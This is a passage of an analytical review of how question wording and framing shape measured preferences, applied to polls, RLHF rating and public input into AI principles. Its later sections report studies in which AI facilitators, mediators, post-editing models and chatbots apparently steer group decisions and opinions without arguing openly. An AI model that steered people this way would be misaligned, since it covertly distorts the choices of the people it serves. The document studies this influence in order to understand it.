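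PRISM's participants then rated real answers from 21 language models, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what they said they valued with what they rewarded. The questionnaire had left out length, formatting and phrases of refusal, but these were at least as closely related to the ratings as text-based measures of the qualities it listed. People who gave a quality high priority favoured answers from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on its text measure. Their stated priorities were therefore related to what they rewarded, and the text measures may just have been poor. Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation.

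Describing a concrete situation can change how important people say a value is. In a pilot for *LKValues* (2026), a survey of Sri Lankan values for use in training AI, many people chose "not very important" options when asked directly about "political freedom", but endorsed it more strongly when a question described a situation in which it was at stake. *LKValues* attributes this to the term being unfamiliar. That may be right, but a situation also adds details that can make a value more attractive.

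### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

The best-known dispute about wording in this field concerns the Moral Machine, a website that collected 40 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people. Users chose who would die when a self-driving car could not avoid killing someone. In results published in 2018, they strongly preferred to spare people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also preferred, less strongly, to spare women and physically fit people. Users had no way to say that the car should ignore a person's age or sex.

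In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler versions of these questions. Some had to choose which group the car should kill, while others could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally. The Moral Machine's designers, led by Edmond Awad, replied with unpublished data from 585,531 of their users, who had been given a slider for each feature and could leave it in the middle.

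| Choice | Two options only | "Treat equally" also offered | Slider with a midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 88% save women | 98% treat equally | Equality most common |
| High or low status | High status favoured | Equality most common | Equality most common |
| Children or elderly people | Children favoured | About 80% treat equally | The young favoured |
| More or fewer people | More favoured | More favoured | More favoured |

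The answers about women and men are consistent. Someone who wants the car to ignore sex may still save the woman if the only alternative is to save the man. The two-option question measures how people would break a tie, and a developer who treated the answers as instructions would build a car that favors women, which almost nobody asked for.

Awad and colleagues objected that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. One could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (93 per cent), fitness (89) and status (85), but 53 per cent now wanted the car to spare people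 who were obeying the law over people who were breaking it. Awad and colleagues pointed out that support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions. The second study also used a different group of participants, so the new wording may not explain the whole drop.

People preferred equal treatment on sex and status under both methods that allowed it, which is good evidence that they don't want cars to discriminate in these ways. It is still unclear whether they want cars to give priority to the young. The phrase "treat equally" may have attracted people who would accept some preference for children. But the slider users had just made 13 forced choices, and each slider started near the position those choices implied, which may have drawn them towards saving the young.

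### How agreement became a constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, let members of the public write rules for a chatbot in 2023. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could then add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, participants contributed 1,127, and 275 remained after moderation.

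To choose among these, the organisers used the voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. One with 95 and 40 per cent scores only 0.38. A majority could not carry a statement that the smaller group largely rejected, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. The organisers set the cut-off so that their list of rules, which they called a constitution, would contain as many separate ideas as the one Anthropic already used.

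The median score was 0.70, and Huang and colleagues conclude that there is common ground on how AI should behave. Part of that agreement probably comes from the form of the statements, since most named one good quality without mentioning what might have to be given up for it. Two of the organisers' own statements did rank competing values, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were excluded because neither got enough support across the two groups. Under the final constitution, the model should prefer the response least likely to harm the user and also the one that most respects human autonomy. These are close to the two principles that 60 people each endorsed in the invented example, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

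The organisers also had to reword the statements. In constitutional AI, the training method they used, a model compares possible responses according to written principles, so each statement had to become an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The organisers tried to change as little as possible, but the rewording still changed the meaning, because a person can think an assistant should be respectful without wanting the most respectful answer every time.

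One of the resulting principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's constitution declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution wrote one. People who voted against a scary AI may well have had no objection to scary stories. Similarly, a participant's rule, "Never sexually harass", became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users", which is about how users see the AI's behavior rather than the behavior itself.

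The story is a single example that the researchers picked to show a difference between the models. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. It also describes earlier work in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made an assistant fairly harmless, while specific principles were better at steering the details of its behaviour. The wording of a principle can therefore matter both when people vote on it and when a model learns from it.

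Moderation also affected the result. For instance, the organisers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not give the model that ability. Removing it was reasonable, but it meant that nobody found out whether the public wanted AI to do this.

### Ranking answers instead of principles

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several sensitive requests and explained their choices. The company compared their rankings with those of an AI model told to apply OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. On average, people agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

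Ranking concrete answers avoids the problem of principles that hardly anyone opposes, but the results then depend partly on the choice of examples, as they did on wording before. OpenAI selected the requests, and a model wrote the answers. Participants also judged each case in isolation, so they could rank answers to a request for erotica, for example, without having to think about children's safety. The 80 per cent figure is also weaker support for the Model Spec than it looks. As OpenAI acknowledges, earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model read the document, so some of the agreement may come from that training.

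OpenAI then had to turn the rankings into rules. If most people preferred a balanced answer on whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, that could support a rule that the assistant should always present both sides, or one that it should do so only when the evidence is mixed. OpenAI had both a researcher and an AI model propose changes to the Model Spec, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

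The same participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents these criteria in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria, and it includes neither of these two.

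To make the core version, a language model first rewrote every criterion as something an answer *should* do. People had rated a one-sided stance on basic income negatively, and in the core version this became a criterion that answers should give thorough arguments on both sides. But an answer that says very little can avoid a one-sided stance without giving those arguments. People don't always treat a statement and its reversal as equivalent, as the old experiments on "forbid" and "not allow" showed.

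In a follow-up test, both versions predicted which of two answers a person would prefer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They agreed with each other on about 90 per cent of pairs, so removing the conflicts made little difference in this test. But all the answers were variations on one that the original participants had ranked highest, so the answers may not have differed much on the disputed points.

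### Does rewording change how people rate AI answers?

Developers also learn what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The raters' instructions serve as the survey question.

Those instructions may reflect the developer's preferences more than the raters'. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the designers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, who wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about difficult cases, and tended to turn away raters who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. The designers were open about this, but calling the result "human preferences" would be misleading.

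Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested the effect of changing only the question. Participants compared a vehicle's routes through a simple computer game. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers' aim resembled heresthetic because they wanted different answers from the same preferences.

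The effects were small. Only the question about immediate outcomes shifted answers significantly in the intended direction. In a second version of the game that involved chance, neither new question did so, and one shifted answers significantly towards a standard the researchers had not intended. With only nine or ten people per group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect. The questions also asked about different things, so the experiments tested a change in the standard of judgement more than a rewording of the same question.

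Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared wordings that were much closer in meaning, though the differences were in the material people rated rather than in the question. In a dataset where 100 people had scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100, the researchers found three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent. The same person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

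Ratings also vary when the wording stays the same. In PRISM, one participant saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Nobody in the harmfulness dataset rated an identical request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency. They also ran a survey with minor changes of wording, in which about 13 per cent of people gave inconsistent scores, but it had only 15 participants and was not a controlled experiment.

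The most direct test would be a split-ballot experiment on the principles themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing "AI should be honest" with "AI should not deceive users", but they did not run the comparison. Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises did not include one like it, and they did not test whether it matters which of two competing values a statement names first. PRISM randomised the order of its questions for each participant, which stops the order from favouring one quality overall but does not measure the effect of order.

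Even the suggested pair is not quite equivalent, because an assistant that refuses to answer deceives nobody but isn't fully open. "Rate how harmful this request is" and "Rate how dangerous this request is" would be a closer match. Researchers could give each instruction to a random half of the raters, then train one model on each set of ratings to see whether the wording changes what users get.

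## Can a group's preferences be measured without a frame?

Any question about a political proposal has to describe it, and a description that mentions some effects leaves out others. Most political issues therefore probably have no neutral wording. We may still be able to learn what people want from wordings that aren't neutral, just as a baker with one scale that reads too heavy and another that reads too light knows that the true weight lies between the two readings.

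### Is there a preference to find?

In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found choices on which people didn't seem to have a preference before they were asked. They offered pairs of bets, such as a near-certain chance of winning $4 and a one-in-three chance of winning $16. Many people said they would rather play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

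Slovic's article *The Construction of Preference* describes the view that grew out of such results, that people often construct their preferences when somebody asks for them. In a book of the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) ask in what sense preferences exist at all if different ways of asking put the options in a different order. People don't construct every preference, however. The two bets were hard to compare because they were worth almost the same on average, but nobody would need to construct a preference between $4 and $400.

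Some constructed preferences also disappear quickly. Simon (2008) found that preferences that shifted while people were making a decision returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If those preferences had a starting point, people had not constructed them entirely on the spot.

Surveys show a similar mixture. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, cite a Cold War experiment in which 37 per cent of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States. The figure was 73 per cent among those first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. They conclude that people partly use the questionnaire to decide what their attitudes are. But the earlier question also gave people a reason to say yes, since it is unfair to demand access and refuse it to the other side. Some could have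 believed in fairness for years without applying it to reporters.

People sometimes give different answers even when the question is identical. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, 23 per cent changed their answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected if everyone answered at random. Better wording hardly reduced the figure, and Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people make decisions.

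Jenke and King's figure doesn't mean that 23 per cent of people have no preference. Someone who chooses X 87 times out of 100 will give different answers in about 23 per cent of pairs of interviews. A whole population with leanings that strong would produce the figure, but so would one in which 46 per cent choose at random between the two options and everyone else always gives the same answer. In either case, randomness makes opinion look more evenly divided than it is. If 70 per cent lean that strongly towards X and 30 per cent lean equally strongly the other way, a poll will find about 65 per cent for X, even if the question is fair.

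The political theorist Lisa Disch argues, in a 2011 article and in *Making Constituencies* (2021), that representatives help to form citizens' interests and the groups they belong to, rather than simply responding to interests that already exist. Residents who worry separately about noise, water and electricity costs, for example, may become opponents of data centres only when a campaign gives them a common demand. A pollster who wants to know what these residents thought before they encountered any politics may find complaints but no position on the bill. For Disch, representation is more democratic when it encourages the people represented to object. This standard is useful for judging the whole political process, but a pollster can't use it to choose between two questions.

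The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez doubts that people should always try to escape frames. In *Frame It Again* (2020), he argues that a rational person can knowingly value the same action differently under different descriptions, because each description brings out something that matters. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers obeying the goddess to failing his army, and failing his army to killing his daughter, although he knows that obeying the goddess means killing his daughter.

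Bermúdez's argument works well for someone who likes an AI bill as a safety measure and dislikes it as an addition to the bureaucracy, but poorly for someone who changes their mind between "200 saved" and "400 die", because neither wording adds a reason. Since Agamemnon still has to decide in the end, a pollster who accepts the argument should show people both descriptions and then ask for a decision, instead of looking for a third description without a frame.

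### Counting the people whom the wording doesn't sway

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what can be learned from two biased wordings of a question when each person answers only one. Suppose a pollster assigns the wordings at random, and 70 per cent choose X under wording A but 40 per cent under wording B. Suppose also that anyone who would choose X under B would also choose it under A.

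Anyone who chooses X under B would then also choose it under A, so 40 per cent of people always choose X. Anyone who rejects X under A would also reject it under B, so 30 per cent never choose it. The remaining 30 per cent choose X only under A. Among the 70 per cent who would answer consistently, 57 per cent (40 out of 70) choose X. Goldin and Reck assume that consistent answers reveal what people prefer. The people whose answers depend on the wording might all prefer X or all prefer the alternative, so X's support in the whole population could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent.

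The result is much less informative if a wording can push people in opposite directions. The word "safety" might attract most people to a bill but put off a few who distrust officials who use it. The table compares the first case with the most extreme one that fits the same poll results.

| | Wording pushes everyone the same way | As many as possible react the opposite way |
|---|---|---|
| Choose X under both wordings | 40% | 10% |
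| Choose X under neither | 30% | 0% |
| Choose X only under A | 30% | 60% |
| Choose X only under B | 0% | 30% |
| Possible support for X in the population | 40–70% | 10–100% |

Goldin and Reck point out that if a wording can push different people in opposite directions, a majority may choose X under both wordings even though most people prefer the alternative. People who answer partly by chance cause a milder version of the same problem, because they will sometimes choose X only under wording B.

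The method works only if both wordings offer the same choice. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. This isn't a framing effect, because the season changes what the person wants. The questions about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" don't offer the same choice, since people have different programmes in mind. Roper's 1940 questions about speeches against democracy come closer. If we count everyone who didn't choose a ban as not wanting one, and assume that nobody was more likely to favour a ban under "forbid" than under "not allow", support for a ban was between 46 per cent (the "forbid" result) and 62 per cent (the "not allow" result). On the same assumptions, it was about 55 per cent among people whose answer wouldn't have depended on the wording.

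Goldin and Reck suggest that the best guide for a referendum may sometimes be the consistent voters, those who would vote the same way under either wording. Suppose that a proposal needs 60 per cent and gets 70 per cent under one wording and 46 per cent under another. If half the voters see each wording, it fails with 58 per cent. But if the consistent voters are 76 per cent of the electorate, with 46 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against, the proposal passes among them with 60.5 per cent.

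Passing the proposal on that basis would ignore almost a quarter of the electorate, who may want something different from the rest. In data on company pension plans, Goldin and Reck found that how easily the default option swayed employees was strongly related to whether they preferred to join the plan. They suggest estimating what the swayed people want from the choices of consistent people with similar characteristics, such as age and income. Researchers could also vary how easily people are swayed, for instance by putting some under time pressure, and see whose answers change. Either way, they have to assume that what they learn about one group also holds for another.

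### Does discussion uncover a shared dimension?

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer questions about an issue, receive briefing materials, spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answer the same questions again. List, Luskin and colleagues asked in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013) whether this leads people to judge the options along the same issue dimension. Political scientists call preferences of this kind single-peaked, and they rule out majority cycles.

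The example of the three councillors and the empty plot shows why this doesn't require agreement on what to build. Suppose they come to see the choice as being about how green the plot should be, with the park at one end, the car park at the other, and the library with its garden in between. Carla still wants the car park most, but she now ranks the library above the park because the library is closer to the car park on that scale. The library then beats both other options and the cycle disappears, although the three still have different first choices.

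List and colleagues looked at 13 issues from nine deliberative polls. For each issue, they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single ordering of the options, before and after deliberation.

| Previous public attention | Issues | Average change in the share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Six on Texas electricity policy, one on sharing property tax near New Haven | +14.1 points |
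| Moderate | Three on the goals of Texas electricity policy | +11.6 points |
| High | British monarchy, Australian republic, New Haven airport | −0.6 points |

Agreement on the best option increased on only 4 of the 13 issues, so people weren't simply adopting the same view. The share also rose more among participants who did well on factual questions afterwards, by 14.7 points compared with 5.2 for the others. List and colleagues take this as evidence that people were learning and thinking, not just copying political leaders.

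One objection is that briefing materials are frames too. The organisers choose the options, facts and arguments, and participants may learn the shared dimension from these choices. In the councillors' case, whoever writes the briefing can pick the winner by deciding which option goes in the middle of that dimension. Suppose the briefing arranges the options by whom they serve, with the library for residents at one end, the car park for visiting shoppers at the other, and the park, which both groups use, in the middle. Ben still wants the library most but now ranks the park second, so the park beats both rivals even though no councillor's first choice has changed.

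List and colleagues' results don't rule out this objection. The effect was largest on issues that participants had known little about, where the briefing would have had the most influence, and among those who had apparently learned the most. Electricity companies commissioned six of the nine polls, but that doesn't make the materials biased, and participants could put their own questions to experts who disagreed with one another. Organisers could test the objection by giving random halves of a sample different briefings that both sides accept as balanced, then checking whether the two halves settle on the same dimension.

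A politically mixed panel can reduce the problem but not remove it. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes an event on democratic reform for which liberal and conservative political scientists compiled the proposals. Such a panel can stop either side from stacking the list, but participants won't discuss a reform that no panel member thought of. Having an AI system run the discussion doesn't avoid this, because someone still has to decide what it presents.

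Deliberation also changes what a poll measures. The Condorcet winner changed on 8 of the 13 issues after the weekend of deliberation. The later result may be a better guide to policy, but it estimates what the public would want after a similar weekend, which most voters will never have.

The Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey on AI was a much shorter exercise of this kind. It described a proposal that AI programs must pass tests before companies or agencies use them for decisions such as loans and hiring, and then gave respondents five arguments on each side. Between 59 and 69 per cent found each opposing argument convincing, but 79 per cent favoured the proposal in the end. In the first pair, 83 per cent found the argument in favour convincing and 60 per cent the argument against, so at least 43 per cent must have found both convincing. Respondents could see the merits of both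 sides and still make a decision, as Bermúdez would expect.

The questionnaire wasn't neutral, however. The description, which came before any of the arguments, compared the tests to those for new drugs, a central point in the first supporting argument. The supporting argument also came first in all five pairs. The majority was so large that these choices probably didn't decide the result, but they may well have increased the margin.

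### Can an average hide the majority?

Researchers can vary several features of a proposal at once instead of asking about one description. In a conjoint design, people repeatedly choose between two profiles whose features the researchers set at random. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Their proposals for regulating AI promoted either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally.

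People chose proposals that promoted safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that promoted innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. People chose safety more often in every country, although the difference in China could have been due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that citizens generally put safety before innovation and that current regulation, especially in the United States, does not match what they want.

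But such a gap doesn't show what most people prefer. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, point out that political scientists often read conjoint results as majority preferences, which the average effect doesn't measure. It combines how many people prefer a feature with how much the feature matters to their choices, so it can be positive even when most people prefer the alternative.

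An invented example with the same three features shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that 40 per cent of people always choose the safer of two proposals. The other 60 per cent prefer innovation, but consider it only when the proposals match on both other features. The first group chooses safety proposals 75 per cent of the time and innovation proposals 25 per cent, a gap of 50 points. The second group favours innovation by only 12.5 points, because the other features usually decide its choice.

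| Population | Share preferring safety | Average gap in favour of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 40% decide by safety first, 60% use innovation as a tie-breaker | 40% | 12.5 points |
| Everyone uses safety as a tie-breaker | 100% | 12.5 points |

Lundgren and Tallberg's result would therefore be consistent with anything from a clear minority favoring safety to near unanimity. Other polls make a majority likely, but this experiment can't establish one. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), which also uses a conjoint design, warns against treating its averages as majority preferences.

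The average effect is still useful for a different purpose. Ganter (2023), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, distinguishes measuring what people prefer from measuring how a feature affects a profile's chance of being chosen. A party deciding whether to add a safety clause to its programme wants to know how many votes the clause would gain, so it should give more weight to voters who care a great deal about the clause than to those who barely care. When all combinations of features are equally likely, the average effect is proportional to a difference in Borda scores. Researchers who use it have therefore chosen one voting rule over another, and Riker's problem that different rules produce different winners applies to the survey too.

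Conjoint designs also have their own frames. Lundgren and Tallberg introduced each set of choices with a balanced account of benefits and risks, but every proposal promoted either innovation or safety. A respondent who thought safety rules would help innovation, by making people more willing to use AI, had no way to say so.

### What would make a question fair?

One practical test of a poll question's wording is whether informed people on both sides would accept it before seeing the results. The jointly worded poll on SB 1047 came close to meeting this test. Each side has a reason to object to phrases that hurt it, so opponents who write a question together are likely to catch more loaded language than one careful pollster would.

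Their agreement doesn't protect people who didn't help write the question. Supporters of a single national AI standard and supporters of state laws could write a balanced question about those two policies and leave out a federal minimum, which might beat both. A fair question therefore needs both balanced language and the realistic alternatives, including the present law if it would remain in force when a bill fails. It should describe what the proposal would do and whom it would cover. It should also let people say they are unsure, or weak leanings will look like support.

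If the two sides can't agree on a wording, each can write its own and the pollster can assign respondents to one at random. Publishing both results is better than averaging them, because the average depends on how many wordings each side contributed. A sponsor could test six favourable questions and two hostile ones, then report a favourable average. To prevent this, the pollster should fix the list of wordings in advance and publish every result with the name of whoever wrote the question.

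If a majority still supports a proposal when its opponents word the question, that is strong evidence of support, provided that the wording doesn't push many people towards the proposal. Pollsters can check this by asking some people the question in both sides' wording, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer. They also need a comparison group that gets the same wording twice. If 30 per cent change their answer when the wording changes, and 23 per cent change it when the wording stays the same, only the 7-point difference is evidence of a framing effect.

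## Can AI systems reshape the choices a group faces?

A chatbot that argues with a voter about immigration is using persuasion, which Riker called rhetoric. An AI system that summarises a meeting, drafts the options for a vote or picks the next issue to discuss can change the outcome without arguing for anything. Committee chairs and clerks have always had this power, and AI systems are starting to do their work, including in short meetings where nobody would pay for a human facilitator.

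### Dividing money with an AI facilitator

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested such systems at Google DeepMind. They put 879 people into groups of three to help divide $7,200 in real donations among nine charities. In each round, each member privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed it with the group online for five minutes, and then gave a final split. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the donations.

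In the larger of two experiments, 225 groups each did one round with no facilitator and two with AI facilitators. One facilitator mainly summarised, while the other asked questions when it detected problems such as hasty agreement. Neither significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely. But the groups divided the money differently. The average share for the Global Fund for Women, one of three charities sharing the budget, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The average share across the three charities is a third, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical share.

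After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators made unusual proposals more influential by repeating them. Suppose one member casually suggests giving 10 per cent to a charity to which the others would give about 30. If the facilitator repeats the 10 per cent figure and asks whether everyone agrees, the discussion starts from there.

The study was not designed to detect steering, and it involved at least 18 comparisons (two facilitators for each of nine charities). But both differences for the Global Fund for Women had p < 0.001, and the probability of even one such difference arising by chance in 18 comparisons is under 2 per cent. The explanation for the shift is less certain than the shift itself, because no experiment varied whether the facilitator repeated proposals. The study also had no human facilitators, who might have steered the groups just as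 much.

Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, and many said it helped everyone to be heard. Yet they took turns just as unequally as before. Right after each round, they rated how heard they had felt at an average of 4.4 out of 5 with a facilitator and 4.5 without. Participants' approval is therefore a poor safeguard against steering, especially because the shift appears only in averages over many groups.

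A facilitator that changes a group's decision may also improve it. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the correct candidate. With either of two kinds of AI facilitation, 26 of 46 groups succeeded, compared with about a third of groups on their own. The charity task had no correct answer, so it is unclear whether its facilitators improved the decisions or distorted them.

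### Who writes the options?

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each participant writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. Participants then rank and criticise statements, which the system revises.

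Zaghouani (2026) reports in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* that more than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations, and over 56 per cent preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators. Groups also ended up less divided, so some people had changed their minds. But the system can also influence a group without changing anyone's mind, because it writes the options. Suppose 100 residents are discussing a data centre.

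| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Refuse it | Allow it with conditions | Approve it |
| 35 | Approve it | Allow it with conditions | Refuse it |
| 25 | Allow it with conditions | Approve it | Refuse it |

Allowing it with conditions is the Condorcet winner, beating refusal by 60 to 40 and approval by 65 to 35. If the model drafts only the approval and refusal statements, approval wins by 60 to 40, even if the model predicts every ranking perfectly and counts the votes fairly.

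Tessler and colleagues recognise this problem. The original system avoided exact duplicates but did nothing else to make its drafts diverse. Participants can respond by asking for conditions in their criticisms, but the same model still writes the next drafts.

In the 2024 Habermas Machine experiments, with groups of up to five, the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion, and the revised ones gave minority views more than proportional weight. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested ordinary summaries of 3,000 written opinions on ten questions. These tended to under-represent minority positions and were affected by the order of the opinions. The Habermas Machine's good record in small groups therefore doesn't show that an AI system can fairly summarise a public consultation.

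For large groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would look for common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. But whoever assigned the seats would have some of the power of someone who draws electoral districts. If each layer followed its majority, 216 residents, six at each of six tables in each of six clusters, could decide the result. This is a worst case, because the system looks for statements with broad support, and random seating would make such an arrangement very unlikely.

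Some critics object to the aim of consensus itself. Zaghouani reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised around reaching it. A more practical objection, which Tessler and colleagues share, is that a system rewarded for broad endorsement may produce bland statements. Such statements leave much of the real choice to whoever fills in the details. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users, and found a trade-off between how well statements represented the agents and how easily a policymaker could act on them. The most representative method scored about 2 out of 5 for ease of action, while a method told to be specific scored 3 to 4 but was less representative. AI models gave all these scores, so they are only a rough guide.

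### Editing posts and adding context

AI systems also mediate communication between people who never meet as a group. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed in the posts, and different companies' models tended to shift them in similar directions. One Google model made posts more favourable to every topic tested except atheism.

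Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated the long-run effect with a mathematical model in which people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions they see around them. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, the average is 0.40, and AI editing moves every post a fifth of the way towards 0.60, so that the average post expresses an opinion of 0.44. If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.3, and everyone is equally influential, the average opinion settles at about 0.46. The long-run shift is 1.6 times the initial one because people react to edited posts and then write posts that the AI edits again. In simulations on real social networks, the shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias.

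Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the bias in the posts but only simulated its effect on people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to doubt the simulation. People's views moved a good deal when researchers told a model to argue for one side, but when models discussed the subject without such instructions, differences in their political leanings had no detectable effect on people's views.

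Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X in which the AI model Grok supplies three points of context. They ran X's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's points supported the post's position and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4 per cent opposed it. One guideline, to challenge "mainstream narratives", accounted for most of the difference. Without it, neither kind of bias was statistically significant.

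That guideline doesn't mention abortion, so the result is not evidence that X wanted this particular slant. The researchers also didn't test whether the added context changed readers' opinions, but another experiment makes such an effect plausible. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary moved towards its position, including in their support for policies.

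### Chatbots and budget choices

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans to rate their preferred level of defence spending from 1 to 8, before and after talking to one of three chatbots. Two appealed to fiscal responsibility, one to argue for lower defence spending and the other to argue for higher.

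| Chatbot | Average change in preferred spending |
|---|---|
| For lower spending | −0.44 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| For higher spending | +0.18 |

Only the chatbot for higher spending differed significantly from the neutral one. Wise and colleagues conclude that framing alone can shift such choices, but they also instructed both chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user. The experiment therefore tested framing and advocacy together.

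They also report a backfire effect among people whose values clashed with the chatbot's, but their figures give little support for this. After talking to the chatbot that favored lower spending, 12 of 35 conservatives wanted higher spending than before, but so did 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral chatbot. About half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot that favored higher spending kept their original answer.

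Wise and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Fisher and colleagues that comes closer to showing a framing effect. Politically biased models changed how people divided a budget, even against their party loyalties. The models differed mainly in whether they framed the issue as one of security or fairness.

The largest effects come from open persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, conversations with chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of up to a minute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) matched AI against elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political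 actions* (2026) extends the research from opinions to signing real petitions. These results matter for elections, but they can't show how much power an AI system gains by drafting the options, because participants were responding to arguments.

### What could more capable systems add?

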